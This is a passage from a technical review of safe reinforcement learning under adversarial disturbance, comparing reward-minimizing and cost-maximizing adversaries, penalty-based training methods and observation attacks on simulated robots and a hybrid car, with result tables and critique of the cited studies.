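where R_max is the largest reward for one step and δ is the smallest safety value, before scaling, that any safe policy reaches. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, K must be at least 2,020.

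If δ is zero, no finite K satisfies this condition. This is true of the car, because a full push raises its speed from the commanded 0.8 to exactly 1.0, where the margin is zero. For such cases, Rao and colleagues prove that the loss of return shrinks to zero as K grows, provided that requiring a tiny positive margin would reduce the return by only a tiny amount.

They also measured this loss exactly for the point mass that earns the most reward just outside its permitted range, using a grid of 60,379 states and no disturbances. The policy matched the best safe return with K = 20,000, but fell short by 0.54 on average with K = 10,000 and by 5.61 with K = 1,000. A simpler method, which learns reward and safety separately and then picks the most rewarding safe action, fell short by 0.30. None of these policies broke the constraint.

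The convergence theorem also depends on two strong assumptions. Learning must end up near a safe solution, and the safety critic must already give clearly negative values to disturbances that can take the agent out of the robust invariant set. The second assumption could plausibly fail, because the safety critic predicts what happens if the current adversary continues. If that adversary mostly slows a vehicle down, the critic may fail to predict the harm from repeated sideways drifts, as the maximum cost attacker's critic did in the lane example.

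### Results for the joint operator

For larger tasks, Rao and colleagues approximate the operator with neural networks. The safety critic learns at twice the rate of the joint critic so its estimates keep up with the changing policy. They tested five training runs of each method, each for 300 episodes, with an adversary pushing the robot's torso. Each cell below gives the average return, then the average cost. The labels v0 and v1 mark versions of the benchmark tasks.

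| Task | Joint operator | Safety filter | Lagrangian PPO | Lagrangian SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, must not fall | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0.00 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Ant, speed limit (v1) | 941 / 0.00 | 633 / 0.00 | 63 / 1.03 | 582 / 0.97 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit (v0) | 1,783 / 0.00 | 986 / 0.01 | 2,214 / 152.87 | 2,256 / 0.15 |
| Walker2d, speed limit (v1) | 2,057 / 0.02 | 576 / 0.21 | 1,178 / 1.52 | 433 / 0.60 |

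Across all eleven tasks, the joint operator's average cost never exceeded 0.03. The Lagrangian agents were much less consistent. Their cost of 152.87 has a standard deviation of 341 across the five runs, so nearly all of it must have come from one run. In that task, the Lagrangian agents also earned more reward than the joint operator, as expected when breaking the limit raises reward.

These results do not show that the Lagrangian adversary caused the failures, because the methods also differ in how they define safety and update their policies. Rao and colleagues tuned K for each task, from 200 to 1,200, taking the largest value that caused neither violations nor unstable training. They describe no similar tuning for the other methods. They also chose the size of the pushes so that anything stronger caused many violations for every method, including their own.

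The cost limit for the Lagrangian agents was zero, so λ could not fall, but it could still stop rising too early, as in the car example. The comparison also includes PCPO, which projects the policy back onto the constraint instead of using a multiplier. Rao and colleagues say that PCPO's adversary also minimizes the Lagrangian, but it is unclear how much weight that adversary gives to cost.

### Why the two worst cases do not merge

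Ganguly and colleagues have a more general objection to a single Lagrangian adversary. Written with a cost instead of their utility, the Lagrangian for the robust problem is

min over ν₁ of R(π, ν₁) − λ · ( max over ν₂ of C(π, ν₂) − κ ).

A single adversary instead computes

min over ν of [ R(π, ν) − λ · (C(π, ν) − κ) ].

The two expressions are equal only if one disturbance is worst for both reward and safety. For the car at a commanded speed of 1.0, with κ = 0 and full-strength pushes, they give:

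| λ | Separate worst cases: 80 − 100λ | Single adversary: smaller of 80 and 120 − 100λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 70 |

The single adversary always gives the more optimistic figure, because no push can both slow the car and speed it up. Once λ reaches 0.4, the difference stays at 40 however much further λ is raised.

Ganguly and colleagues conclude that strong duality no longer holds. Strong duality means that, with the right λ, the Lagrangian problem has the same best value as the original constrained problem. It holds in an ordinary CMDP if some policy strictly satisfies the constraint, and it is the usual justification for Lagrangian training.

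The separation of the two searches does not by itself prove this conclusion. If the agent could pick one of several policies at random before each episode, and the adversary had to choose its rule without knowing which, the robust problem would be convex. Strong duality would then hold under the usual condition, even with two separate adversaries. Ganguly and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, which excludes this solution. They also cite earlier work in which duality generally fails for uncertain environments, and other work that recovers it for restricted sets of policies. In either case, an algorithm with a single Lagrangian adversary solves a different problem from the one the designer posed.

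### A fixed penalty above the limit

Ganguly and colleagues replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed, high λ and penalize only the cost above the limit:

max over π, min over ν, of [ R(π, ν) − λ · max(0, C(π, ν) − κ) ]

They call this a rectified penalty. Unlike the ordinary Lagrangian, it does not reward an agent for staying further below the limit than necessary.

A large λ makes the single adversary treat safe and unsafe policies differently. If no disturbance can take a policy over the limit, the penalty is always zero and the adversary finds the policy's worst return. If some disturbance can, the adversary uses it and the score becomes very low. The agent therefore picks the safe policy with the best worst-case return. With λ = 30, a car that commands 1.0 scores at most 120 − 3,000 = −2,880, while a car that commands 0.8 scores 60.

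For the car, where κ = 0, this formula is the same as the Lagrangian adversary's, but here λ cannot get stuck below 0.4.

A finite penalty still allows small violations. An agent may exceed the cost limit if the extra return is greater than the penalty, so the excess can be as large as the highest possible return divided by λ. In Ganguly and colleagues' pole-balancing task, λ is 30, returns can reach 500 and the cost limit is 30, so the agent could in principle benefit from exceeding the limit by up to about 17.

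Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, learns a model of the environment along with an estimate of the model's uncertainty. At each episode, it

1. picks the agent's policy with the best penalized worst case, using the most favourable model consistent with the data;
2. picks the adversary that does the most harm to this policy under the least favourable model;
3. runs the two together and uses the new data to improve the model.

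Using a favourable model encourages the agent to explore what it does not yet know. The theory then bounds two totals over T episodes:

regret = Σ [ min over ν of R(π*, ν) − min over ν of R(π_t, ν) ]

violation = Σ max(0, C(π_t, ν_t) − κ)

Here π* is the best robustly safe policy, and π_t and ν_t are the policies the algorithm uses in episode t. A safe episode does not offset the violation in an unsafe one. Total regret and total violation both grow more slowly than T, so their averages per episode approach zero.

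The proof assumes that:

- the dynamics, reward, utility, policies and the model's uncertainty all change smoothly;
- with high probability, the true dynamics always lie within the model's stated uncertainty;
- the model's uncertainty shrinks quickly enough as data accumulates;
- λ = T^p, with p between 0 and ½.

Increasing p raises the regret bound but reduces the violation that the penalty leaves behind. Leaving aside factors that depend on the model, the regret bound grows as T^(½+p) and the remaining violation as T^(1−p). With p = ¼, both grow as T^¾, so halving the average per episode takes 16 times as many episodes. The bounds also grow exponentially with episode length, so they are probably of little numerical use for long tasks.

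A more important gap for safety is that the theorem does not directly bound the violation that a purely cost-maximizing adversary could cause. The violation total counts only violations under the adversary that the algorithm used. That adversary minimizes an objective that combines return and penalty, so it may forgo causing a small violation if another disturbance lowers return by more than the penalty.

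### Two adversaries with separate critics

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, Li and colleagues treat the worst cases for safety and return separately. Like their other method based on the safety value, their dually robust actor-critic trains a task policy, a safety policy and a safety adversary, but it also trains a performance adversary that lowers return.

Training works as follows:

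1. The task policy chooses an action. A random choice decides which of the two adversaries supplies the disturbance, and the algorithm stores the result.
2. The reward critics learn to predict return on the assumption that the task policy and the performance adversary act from the next step on.
3. The safety critic learns to predict the lowest margin on the assumption that the safety policy and the safety adversary do.
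4. Each adversary changes so as to lower its own critic's prediction.
5. The safety policy changes so as to raise the safety critic's prediction, and the task policy so as to raise a combined score.

The combined score for an action a in state s is

Q(s, a, d₁) + λ(s) · S(s, a, d₂),

where d₁ comes from the performance adversary and d₂ from the safety adversary. The algorithm therefore evaluates the same action against two different disturbances. For a car that commands 1.0, the first term uses a push of −0.2 and an actual speed of 0.8, while the second uses a push of +0.2 and a margin of −0.2.

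The multiplier λ(s) is a neural network that takes the state as input. Where the safety critic predicts that the safety policy can keep the agent safe, λ(s) falls if the task policy's action is safe and rises if it is not. Where even the safety policy would fail, training pushes λ(s) towards a maximum, λ_max, and the task policy concentrates on reducing the violation. Because the multiplier varies by state, safe states do not offset unsafe ones, as they can with a single multiplier. The printed pseudocode updates the multiplier network to increase its loss, which would reverse these changes in λ(s) and is probably a misprint.

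The exact version of the method, for a finite number of states and deterministic dynamics, needs no multiplier. It repeatedly improves the safety policy and works out which actions stay safe whatever the safety adversary does. From those actions, the task policy picks the ones with the best return against the performance adversary. In states where safety is impossible, the task policy copies the safety policy. Li and colleagues proved that both converge to optimal policies. For the car, commands up to 0.8 are permitted, and the task policy picks 0.8.

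The neural version has weaknesses that the proof does not cover. Because λ_max is finite, a large return may outweigh a very small negative safety value. For example, if λ_max were 100 and the safety value were −0.01, the second term would be only −1.

Switching adversaries at every step may also make sustained attacks rare in the data. In the lane example, a vehicle leaves its lane after five sideways drifts in a row. If each adversary had an even chance of acting at each step, the safety adversary would control all five steps of a given run only 1 time in 32. Training the safety critic as if the safety adversary always acts next can partly make up for this, but the training still requires data from states near the edge of the lane. Keeping the same adversary for a whole episode would provide more of that data.

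### Tuning, compute and likely failures

| Design | What to tune | What to train | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian adversary | Starting value and step size of λ | One agent, one adversary, critics for reward and cost | Violations that raise reward, while λ is low |
| Joint operator | K for each task | One agent, one adversary, a safety critic and a joint critic | Violations that need several disturbances in a row |
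| Rectified penalty | A fixed λ | One agent, two adversaries, two critics, several models of the environment and two policies that choose among them | Violations smaller than about the highest return divided by λ |
| Separate adversaries | λ_max and how often each adversary acts | Two agent policies, two adversaries, three critics and a multiplier network | Sustained attacks that are rare in the training data |

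With the rectified penalty, the algorithm needs two adversaries, one to choose the agent's policy and another to run against that policy. Both minimize the same combination of return and penalty, so neither attacks only reward or only safety.

Every design requires weighing reward against safety, but the effect of a poorly chosen weight depends on the design. With a low λ, a Lagrangian adversary can miss safety violations, while a low K mostly reduces the agent's reward. Errors in K are therefore safer than errors in λ, though Rao and colleagues found that very high values of K could make training unstable.

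Compute is harder to compare. Each of Rao and colleagues' experiments ran for 5 million training steps and took up to four days on one graphics processor. Using two adversaries means training more networks, and if the adversaries take turns, each one controls only part of the simulated experience. The rectified penalty requires a model of the environment, which may reduce the number of real trials needed but adds another source of error.

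Little direct evidence shows which design works best. Ganguly and colleagues compare their algorithm only with an earlier version that has no constraint. Li and colleagues include in their comparison an agent whose single adversary minimizes reward plus a bonus for staying safe, which amounts to a Lagrangian adversary with a fixed λ. That agent violated the constraints heavily, even without disturbances. The bonus may have been too small, so a fairer test would have varied its size.

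## Which adversary finds violations in a trained agent

Liu and colleagues compared five attackers on fixed agents, and later studies repeated parts of the comparison on other tasks.

### Five attackers on six tasks

Liu and colleagues trained agents without an adversary, using PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to the standard algorithm PPO. Three simulated robots (a car, a drone and the four-legged Ant) each learned the Run and Circle tasks with a cost limit of 5. For each task, the researchers trained agents from five random seeds and ran each agent for 50 episodes under every attacker.

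All five attacks supplied false observations within the same budget ε. One used random noise. The other four were the maximum action difference attack, an adaptive version of it, the cost-maximizing attack and the reward-maximizing attack.

Liu and colleagues designed the adaptive version because the original attack ignores cost and may spend most of its effort where the agent is in no danger. The adaptive attack first checks V_c(s), a critic's prediction of the future cost from state s:

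- if V_c(s) ≥ ξ, supply the false observation that changes the agent's action most;
- otherwise, supply the true observation.

The threshold ξ limited the attack to the tenth of states with the highest predicted cost. The cost critic determines when the attack acts, but the attack still maximizes the change in the agent's action, whether or not that change is dangerous.

The table gives the average cost per episode.

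| Task | No attack | Random noise | Action difference | Adaptive | Cost-maximizing | Reward-maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 1.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 |
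| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

Without an attack, every agent type kept its average cost within the limit. The cost-maximizing and reward-maximizing attacks each pushed the average cost over the limit on all six tasks, usually by a wide margin.

On Car-Run and Drone-Run, these two attacks caused almost identical costs, probably because neither could raise the cost much further. A Car-Run episode lasts 200 steps, and the cost of 184 barely varied between episodes. The car presumably needed the first few steps to gain speed and then exceeded the speed limit until the end. Its return rose from 561 to 625 under both attacks, even though the cost-maximizing attack was designed only to raise cost.

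The maximum action difference attack was much less consistent. It left the average cost below 5 on three tasks, and on Car-Run and Car-Circle it caused less cost than random noise. The Car-Circle results fit Liu and colleagues' explanation that losing reward keeps the agent away from risky places. The attack reduced return from 447 to 181 while cost stayed at 4.9, whereas random noise left return at 404 and produced a cost of 29.6.

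The explanation doesn't fit Drone-Run, where the same attack left return almost unchanged, at 351 compared with 346, but raised cost to 48.3. The attack doesn't take into account the direction in which the action changes, so its effect on safety depends on the robot and the task.

Liu and colleagues describe the adaptive version as the stronger of the two, but it caused more cost than the other on only three of the six tasks, and less than random noise on three. One likely reason is that it left about nine observations in ten unchanged, so it used its budget far less often than the other attackers, which had the same budget at each step. The attackers also searched for different lengths of time, up to 60 rounds for the two action-difference attacks and up to 200 for the attacks that used critics.

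### An attack that minimizes return

None of the five attackers directly minimizes return, but an appendix to the same paper tests a minimum-reward attack on four of the tasks. The table compares this attack with the maximum action difference attack.

| Task | Return, no attack | Return, action difference | Return, minimum reward | Cost, minimum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 501 | 497 | 0.0 |
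| Drone-Run | 346 | 351 | 265 | 0.0 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 692 | 498 | 0.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 178 | 68 | 1.2 |

The minimum-reward attack lowered return on all four tasks, as intended, and on three of them by far more than the action difference attack did. But it never raised the average cost above its undisturbed level. For the two Ant tasks, the changes in the appendix imply undisturbed returns of about 678 and 157, somewhat lower than in the main results, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

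A tester using only this attack would have concluded that all four types of agent were safe within the budget. With the same budget, the cost-maximizing attack produced average costs of 184, 79, 66 and 67. These results are the most direct experimental evidence here that an adversary can lower task return and still miss violations. They agree with the car example, where slowing the car kept it below its speed limit.

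The appendix gives no minimum-reward results for Car-Circle or Drone-Circle, the two tasks where they are hardest to predict. On both tasks, all five attacks lowered return and raised cost. On Car-Circle, the attack that lowered return most raised cost least, so a return-minimizing attack might again have seemed harmless. On Drone-Circle, the three attacks that lowered return most all pushed cost well over the limit, so a return-minimizing attack could plausibly have found violations.

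### Why maximizing reward can cause more cost

The reward-maximizing attack caused about twice as much cost as the cost-maximizing attack on Ant-Run and Car-Circle, so the implemented cost maximizer is only an approximation. One likely reason is that its critic estimates future cost as if the disturbance stopped after the current step, a weakness the lane example showed. A true maximizer would also account for later disturbances.

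The reward-maximizing attack has the same limitation, but the limitation may matter less for this attack because reward usually changes sooner than cost. Suppose a robot has a speed limit of 1.0 and normally runs at 0.8. At each step, a false observation can add 0.05 to its speed, and without further disturbance the robot would return to 0.8.

1. At 0.8, an accurate cost critic predicts zero cost for every allowed false observation, because one disturbance cannot take the robot over the limit. The cost-maximizing attack has no direction to follow.
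2. An accurate reward critic predicts slightly more reward for a slightly faster robot, so the reward-maximizing attack adds 0.05.
3. The same happens at 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.
4. At 1.00, the next disturbance takes the robot to 1.05 and breaks the limit.

The reward-maximizing attack thus reaches the violation through a series of small gains. It works because speeding earns more reward, as it does in any tempting version of the task. If the robot normally ran at 0.98, the cost critic would predict a violation immediately, and both attacks could succeed.

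Experiments with other training algorithms suggest that the quality of the critics also matters. Liu and colleagues attacked agents trained with a Lagrangian version of SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience. The cost-maximizing attack caused more cost than the reward-maximizing attack in all eight training settings, four on Car-Circle and four on Car-Run. In one Car-Circle setting, the average cost was 112.5 under the cost-maximizing attack and 43.5 under the reward-maximizing attack. The cost-maximizing attack also caused more cost on both tasks when the agents were trained with CVPO, another algorithm that reuses past experience.

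SAC trains its policy with critics that score individual actions. PPO doesn't, so Liu and colleagues trained such critics separately for the attackers. SAC's cost critic may therefore have been more accurate where the attackers used it, but they did not measure the critics' accuracy. A fourth algorithm, FOCOPS, gave mixed results. The reward-maximizing attack caused more cost than the cost-maximizing attack on Car-Circle (48.9 compared with 31.3) and slightly less on Car-Run (25.1 compared with 27.0).

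They also tried attacks that maximize a weighted sum of the two critics' predictions. On Car-Circle with PPO-Lagrangian agents, the results were:

| Weight on cost | Weight on reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 38.6 |
| 75% | 25% | 84.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 78.3 |
| 25% | 75% | 75.2 |
| 0% | 100% | 89.2 |

Adding a small weight on reward more than doubled the cost. This is consistent with the cost critic often giving no useful direction and the reward critic supplying one. However, the weights don't show how much each critic influenced the search. Predicted returns are probably much larger than predicted costs, so the reward critic may have dominated even with a weight of 25%. The results also varied widely between episodes, and Liu and colleagues saw no clear trend across the mixtures.

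*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* gives more direct evidence of a flat critic, from tests on a small wheeled robot. The robot's cost critic predicted nearly the same cost for every disturbance within the budget. An attack guided by the critic mainly reduced the throttle, and the robot left its track in only 3 of 10 runs. An attack guided by a constraint inferred from recorded safe driving made the robot leave the track in 17 of 19 runs, even though the attacker had no access to the controller's networks.

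The same study reran the cost-maximizing and reward-maximizing attacks in simulation, across 15 combinations of task and budget. In seven of them, the attack guided by the inferred constraint caused more cost than either attack that used the agent's own critics. A tester with full access to the agent can therefore still greatly underestimate the worst case.

### The exception on Drone-Circle

The usual ranking reverses in Drone-Circle, where the maximum action difference attack caused the highest cost, 42.0, followed by its adaptive version at 29.0. The cost-maximizing and reward-maximizing attacks caused costs of 24.1 and 20.0. They also reduced the return from 707 to 153 and 122 respectively, although the reward-maximizing attack is designed to raise it.

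Early crashes could explain both results, because they cut short both reward and cost. Liu and colleagues don't report episode lengths under attack, but a rough calculation shows how much difference they could make. Suppose an undisturbed episode lasts the full 300 steps and an attacked drone earns reward at its usual rate until it crashes:

| Attack | Return | Implied length in steps | Total cost | Cost per step |
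|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action difference | 265 | 113 | 42.0 | 0.37 |
| Cost-maximizing | 153 | 65 | 24.1 | 0.37 |
| Reward-maximizing | 122 | 52 | 20.0 | 0.39 |

Under these assumptions, the three attacks cause violations at almost the same rate, and the action difference attack has the highest total only because its episodes last longer. The calculation is rough because an attacked drone probably earns less reward per step even before it crashes, and because returns varied widely between episodes.

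*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* offers some support for the explanation. It reports attacks on a Drone-Circle agent that Liu and colleagues released. As the attack budget increased from 0.01 to 0.20, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94% and the average cost per step from 0.092 to 0.264. At the larger budgets, total cost fell because the episodes were so short.

Drone-Circle shows another weakness in the reward-maximizing attack. The reward critic estimates return as if the agent will recover after each disturbance. If repeated disturbances prevent recovery, an attack that seems to raise return at every step can lower it over the episode. The same thing happened on Car-Circle, where return fell from 447 to 296. The theory of tempting policies therefore doesn't explain the violations on these two tasks.

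### A hybrid car and a disputed comparison

*Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV* (Yan and Sun, 2024) applied the same five attacks to a simulated hybrid car on a standard 10.93-kilometre driving cycle. The agent observes the battery's charge and the car's speed and sets the engine's power. Its reward is the negative of the fuel burned, in grams. Its cost is proportional to how far the battery's charge falls outside an allowed range, which narrows at both ends of the trip so that the battery finishes with about the charge it started with.

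This task is tempting for a different reason from the speed-limit tasks. The car can save fuel by running the engine less, but this drains the battery. Yan and Sun trained agents from four random seeds and tested each for 50 episodes with ε = 0.015.

| Attack | Fuel burned (g) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 334.1 | 3.83 |
| Random noise | 334.4 | 3.85 |
| Action difference | 335.6 | 2.57 |
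| Adaptive | 334.0 | 3.79 |
| Cost-maximizing | 333.8 | 5.27 |
| Reward-maximizing | 329.8 | 10.31 |

The reward-maximizing attack again produced the highest cost. It made the car use 1.3% less fuel, which an operator would hardly notice, and raised the cost to 2.7 times its level without an attack. The action difference attack slightly increased fuel use and reduced the cost, so the agent looked safer under that attack than with none.

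The differences between the weaker attacks are too small to mean much. The cost-maximizing attack raised the average from 3.83 to 5.27, but the standard deviations were 3.49 and 4.76. The study also reused the methods of Liu and colleagues, including critics of the undisturbed policy, so it can't show whether a better cost maximizer would have caused more cost than the reward-maximizing attack.

Xu and colleagues tested undefended agents on four similar tasks with a ball and a car. They included no reward-maximizing attack. Their combined attack lowers predicted return and raises predicted cost, with a weight below 1 on cost, and each disturbance must stay close to the previous one. The average costs were:

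| Task | No attack | Action difference | Cost-maximizing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 7.8 | 20.8 | 76.4 | 75.4 |
| Ball-Run | 4.6 | 49.0 | 10.6 | 241.5 |
| Car-Circle | 0.2 | 0.4 | 25.6 | 2.7 |
| Car-Run | 0.0 | 0.2 | 282 | 30.8 |

The Car-Circle result matches the earlier argument that an adversary with a low weight on cost may mostly attack return. The Ball-Run result is evidence against it, because the action difference attack and the combined attack both caused far more cost than the cost-maximizing attack. As with the Ant, the implemented cost maximizer therefore missed much worse disturbances.

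These numbers need independent confirmation. Three of the pairs of mean and standard deviation that Xu and colleagues report are identical to pairs that Liu and colleagues reported earlier for other tasks. For example, the undisturbed cost on Ball-Run, 4.55 with a standard deviation of 6.58, matches the earlier figure for Drone-Circle. The reason is unclear. The Car-Run cost of 282 is also the only average in the table printed without decimals, so a decimal point may be missing. If the true figure is 28.2, the cost-maximizing and combined attacks were about equally effective on that task.

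### From false observations to forces

All of these attacks change only the agent's observations, so an agent that withstands them may still be unsafe when a force pushes it. For example, a car that commands a speed of 1.0 whatever its sensors report would withstand them all, but a forward push of 0.2 would take it over the limit.

An agent that resists false observations may even be worse at handling pushes. A policy that barely responds to its speed sensor is hard to mislead, but it will be slow to brake when a gust really speeds it up. For the same reason, the bound that Liu and colleagues derived from a policy's smoothness doesn't apply to forces.

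When an agent fails an observation test, false observations have made it choose actions that break the cost limit. An action disturbance large enough to produce the same actions would also break the limit, as would an external force that had the same effect on the robot's movement. The test doesn't show how large that force would need to be, because a sensor error of 0.05 may hardly affect one policy's actions and greatly change another's.

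Changes in dynamics have less in common with these attacks. A heavier body or a more slippery floor typically stays the same throughout an episode, while the attacker chooses a new false observation at every step. Such an attacker may find failures that no fixed change in mass or friction would cause, but it may miss failures that occur because the robot responds differently to the same command.

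The effect of the adversary's objective should carry over from false observations to applied forces better than the measured costs do. A robot that slows down earns less and stays below its speed limit, whether a false observation or a headwind slows it. An adversary that applies forces to minimize return should therefore also miss speeding violations. The ranking of the reward-maximizing and cost-maximizing attacks is less likely to carry over, because it changed with the training algorithm and so probably depends on the critics.

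Forces also make falls more likely, but none of the six tasks in the main experiment counts a fall as a violation, because their costs record only position and speed. When a violation stops the robot from earning reward, attacks that ignore cost can do much better. On the wheeled robot, leaving the track ended the run and incurred a reward penalty. An action difference attack with access to the robot's policy network drove it off the track in all five runs, while the attack that followed the cost critic did so in 3 of 10.

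## Whether training against one adversary protects against the other

Suppose the car with a speed limit of 1.0 trains against a reward-minimizing adversary, which slows it by 0.2 at every step. The car learns to command a speed of 1.2, because its actual speed is then 1.0, the fastest the limit allows. Slowing the car is still the best way to lower its return, so the adversary doesn't change. Training ends without violations, but once the disturbance stops, the car drives at 1.2 and breaks the limit at every step.

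A car trained against a cost-maximizing adversary that adds 0.2 to its speed learns to command a speed of 0.8. The table gives each car's return and then its cost over 100 steps.

| Adversary in training | Commanded speed | Slowed by 0.2 | No disturbance | Sped up by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 80 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 120 / 100 |
| Reward-minimizing | 1.2 | 100 / 0 | 120 / 100 | 140 / 100 |
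| Cost-maximizing | 0.8 | 60 / 0 | 80 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Training against the reward-minimizing adversary made the car less safe than training against no adversary. A designer could mix in some undisturbed episodes and apply the cost limit to those too. The car would then command 1.0, because any higher speed would break the limit in the undisturbed episodes. But it would behave exactly like a car trained without an adversary, and a forward push would still take it over the limit.

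In the lane example, by contrast, leaving the lane ends the episode, so a reward-minimizing adversary pushes the car sideways. A car that could steer would learn to correct for these pushes or to keep further from the edge, and both would also help against a cost-maximizing adversary. Training against a reward-minimizing adversary should therefore help with safety only where violations lower the return.

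### A defence that preserves return but not safety

Liu and colleagues compared six ways of training a more robust agent on their six Run and Circle tasks. The cost limit was again 5, and the disturbance budget was the same in training and testing.

One of the six, SA-PPOL, adapts a defence that Zhang and colleagues designed for ordinary reinforcement learning. It uses the maximum action difference attack to find false observations that change the agent's action, then penalizes the agent for responding to them, which makes the policy smoother.

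The smoothing defence preserved the agents' return under the action difference attack, as its designers intended, but did not always keep them safe. Defended agents earned more than undefended agents on all six tasks. On Car-Circle, they earned 324 instead of 181, but their average cost rose from 4.9 to 17.4. The defended agents' average cost exceeded the limit on three of the six tasks.

The next table compares this defence with cost-targeted training, in which the cost-maximizing attacker disturbs the agent while it learns. Each cell gives the average cost under the cost-maximizing attack, then under the reward-maximizing attack.

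| Task | Undefended | Smoothing defence | Cost-targeted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184.0 / 184.1 | 13.8 / 11.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 79.0 / 78.8 | 52.4 / 42.8 | 3.0 / 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 65.6 / 120.7 | 70.5 / 122.7 | 2.2 / 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 38.6 / 89.2 | 126.3 / 94.2 | 1.4 / 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 24.1 / 20.0 | 72.8 / 20.4 | 0.9 / 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 67.4 / 80.6 | 76.5 / 82.2 | 1.9 / 9.0 |

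The smoothing defence helped a great deal on Car-Run and somewhat on Drone-Run. On Car-Run, the cost-maximizing attack raised the undefended car's return by 64 but the defended car's by only 32, so smoothing seems to have halved the speed the attack could add.

On the other four tasks, the defended agents had higher costs than undefended agents under both attacks. The cost-maximizing attack caused more than three times as much cost on Car-Circle and Drone-Circle. The defended car may incur more cost because it keeps circling efficiently while under attack, which can put it outside the safe region for many steps, whereas a car that circles poorly may spend less time there. Under the reward-maximizing attack on Car-Circle, the undefended car's return fell from 447 to 296, while the defended car's rose from 436 to 469.

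### The adversary's objective or the training method

These results don't show that the adversary's objective made the difference, because the two defences also train the agent in different ways. The smoothing defence works as follows:

1. The agent runs episodes without any disturbance.
2. The attacker computes a false observation for each recorded state.
3. The policy update adds a penalty, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, for acting differently on the false observation than on the true one.

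Cost-targeted training has no smoothing penalty. Instead, the attacker is active while the agent runs its episodes, so the agent experiences the violations that the attack causes, and the Lagrange multiplier λ rises in response. With the smoothing defence, λ depends only on the cost measured without an attack, so it may stay low even if an attack would push the agent far over its cost limit.

The action difference attack doesn't minimize return either, so the comparison is between a defence borrowed from ordinary reinforcement learning and one designed for constraints. It doesn't show how a reward-minimizing adversary compares with a cost-maximizing one.

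Liu and colleagues included two more defences that help to separate the effect of the adversary's objective from that of the training method. One keeps the smoothing penalty but uses the cost-maximizing attack to find the false observations. The other trains the agent under random noise. The table gives average costs under the cost-maximizing attack.

| Task | Smoothing, action difference | Smoothing, cost-maximizing | Disturbed episodes, random noise | Disturbed episodes, cost-maximizing |
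|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 13.8 | 3.3 | 183.8 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 52.4 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Ant-Run | 70.5 | 34.3 | 54.5 | 2.2 |
| Car-Circle | 126.3 | 91.1 | 70.9 | 1.4 |
| Drone-Circle | 72.8 | 54.7 | 12.9 | 0.9 |
| Ant-Circle | 76.5 | Failed to learn | 35.7 | 1.9 |

On Car-Circle, switching to the cost-maximizing adversary while keeping the smoothing penalty lowered the cost from 126.3 to 91.1. Keeping that adversary but letting it disturb the training episodes lowered the cost to 1.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from the training method, as it did on Drone-Circle.

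On the three Run tasks, changing the adversary accounted for more than half of the improvement. Two of these results are hard to interpret because the agents also became worse at the task. With the cost-maximizing version of the smoothing defence, undisturbed return was 223 instead of 339 on Drone-Run and 383 instead of 700 on Ant-Run.

Training on disturbed episodes alone wasn't enough either. Agents trained under random noise had an average cost of 183.8 on Car-Run, almost the same as undefended agents. Both the choice of adversary and the training method evidently matter.

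Agents trained with both the smoothing penalty and the reward-maximizing attack performed worst. Their return on Drone-Run was 0.3, and they failed to learn Ant-Run and Ant-Circle. Liu and colleagues explain that this attack finds false observations that lead to highly rewarded actions. The penalty then makes the agent's behaviour on those observations match its less rewarding behaviour on the true ones, so the agent learns to avoid reward.

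The experiment includes no agents trained in disturbed episodes against a reward-minimizing adversary. Testing such agents would show whether cost-targeted training works because the adversary targets cost or whether training against any strong adversary would work too.

### Attacks left out of training

Training against the implemented maximum cost attacker doesn't carry the guarantee that holds for the true cost maximizer. Agents trained this way stayed within the cost limit of 5 under that attacker on all six tasks, but exceeded it on five of them under the reward-maximizing attack.

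Training against the reward-maximizing attack protected agents somewhat better than training against the cost-maximizing attack. Across the same two attacks, those agents exceeded the limit in three of twelve tests, compared with five for agents trained against the cost-maximizing attack. Their cost under the more harmful of the two attacks was also lower on five of the six tasks, for example 2.2 instead of 9.0 on Car-Circle. The reward-maximizing attack may have been a better training adversary because it came closer to the true worst case for cost on some tasks.

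Neither kind of training protected fully against the action difference attack on Drone-Circle. Under that attack, the average cost was 7.6 after cost-targeted training and 12.3 after training against the reward-maximizing attack. Drone-Circle was also the only task where the action difference attack had caused undefended agents more cost than any other attack.

The Drone-Run results show that testing with a single attack can be misleading. Agents trained under random noise had a cost of 0.04 under the cost-maximizing attack, lower than that of any specialized defence that had learned the task. But the reward-maximizing attack raised their cost to 33.3, and the adaptive action difference attack raised it to 31.4.

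Liu and colleagues also tested whether cost-targeted training protects return. They ran the minimum-reward attack on agents trained this way in four of the tasks. The table gives each agent's return under this attack, followed by how much the attack reduced it.

| Task | Undefended | Cost-targeted training |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 497 (65 lost) | 492 (34 lost) |
| Drone-Run | 265 (82 lost) | 211 (62 lost) |
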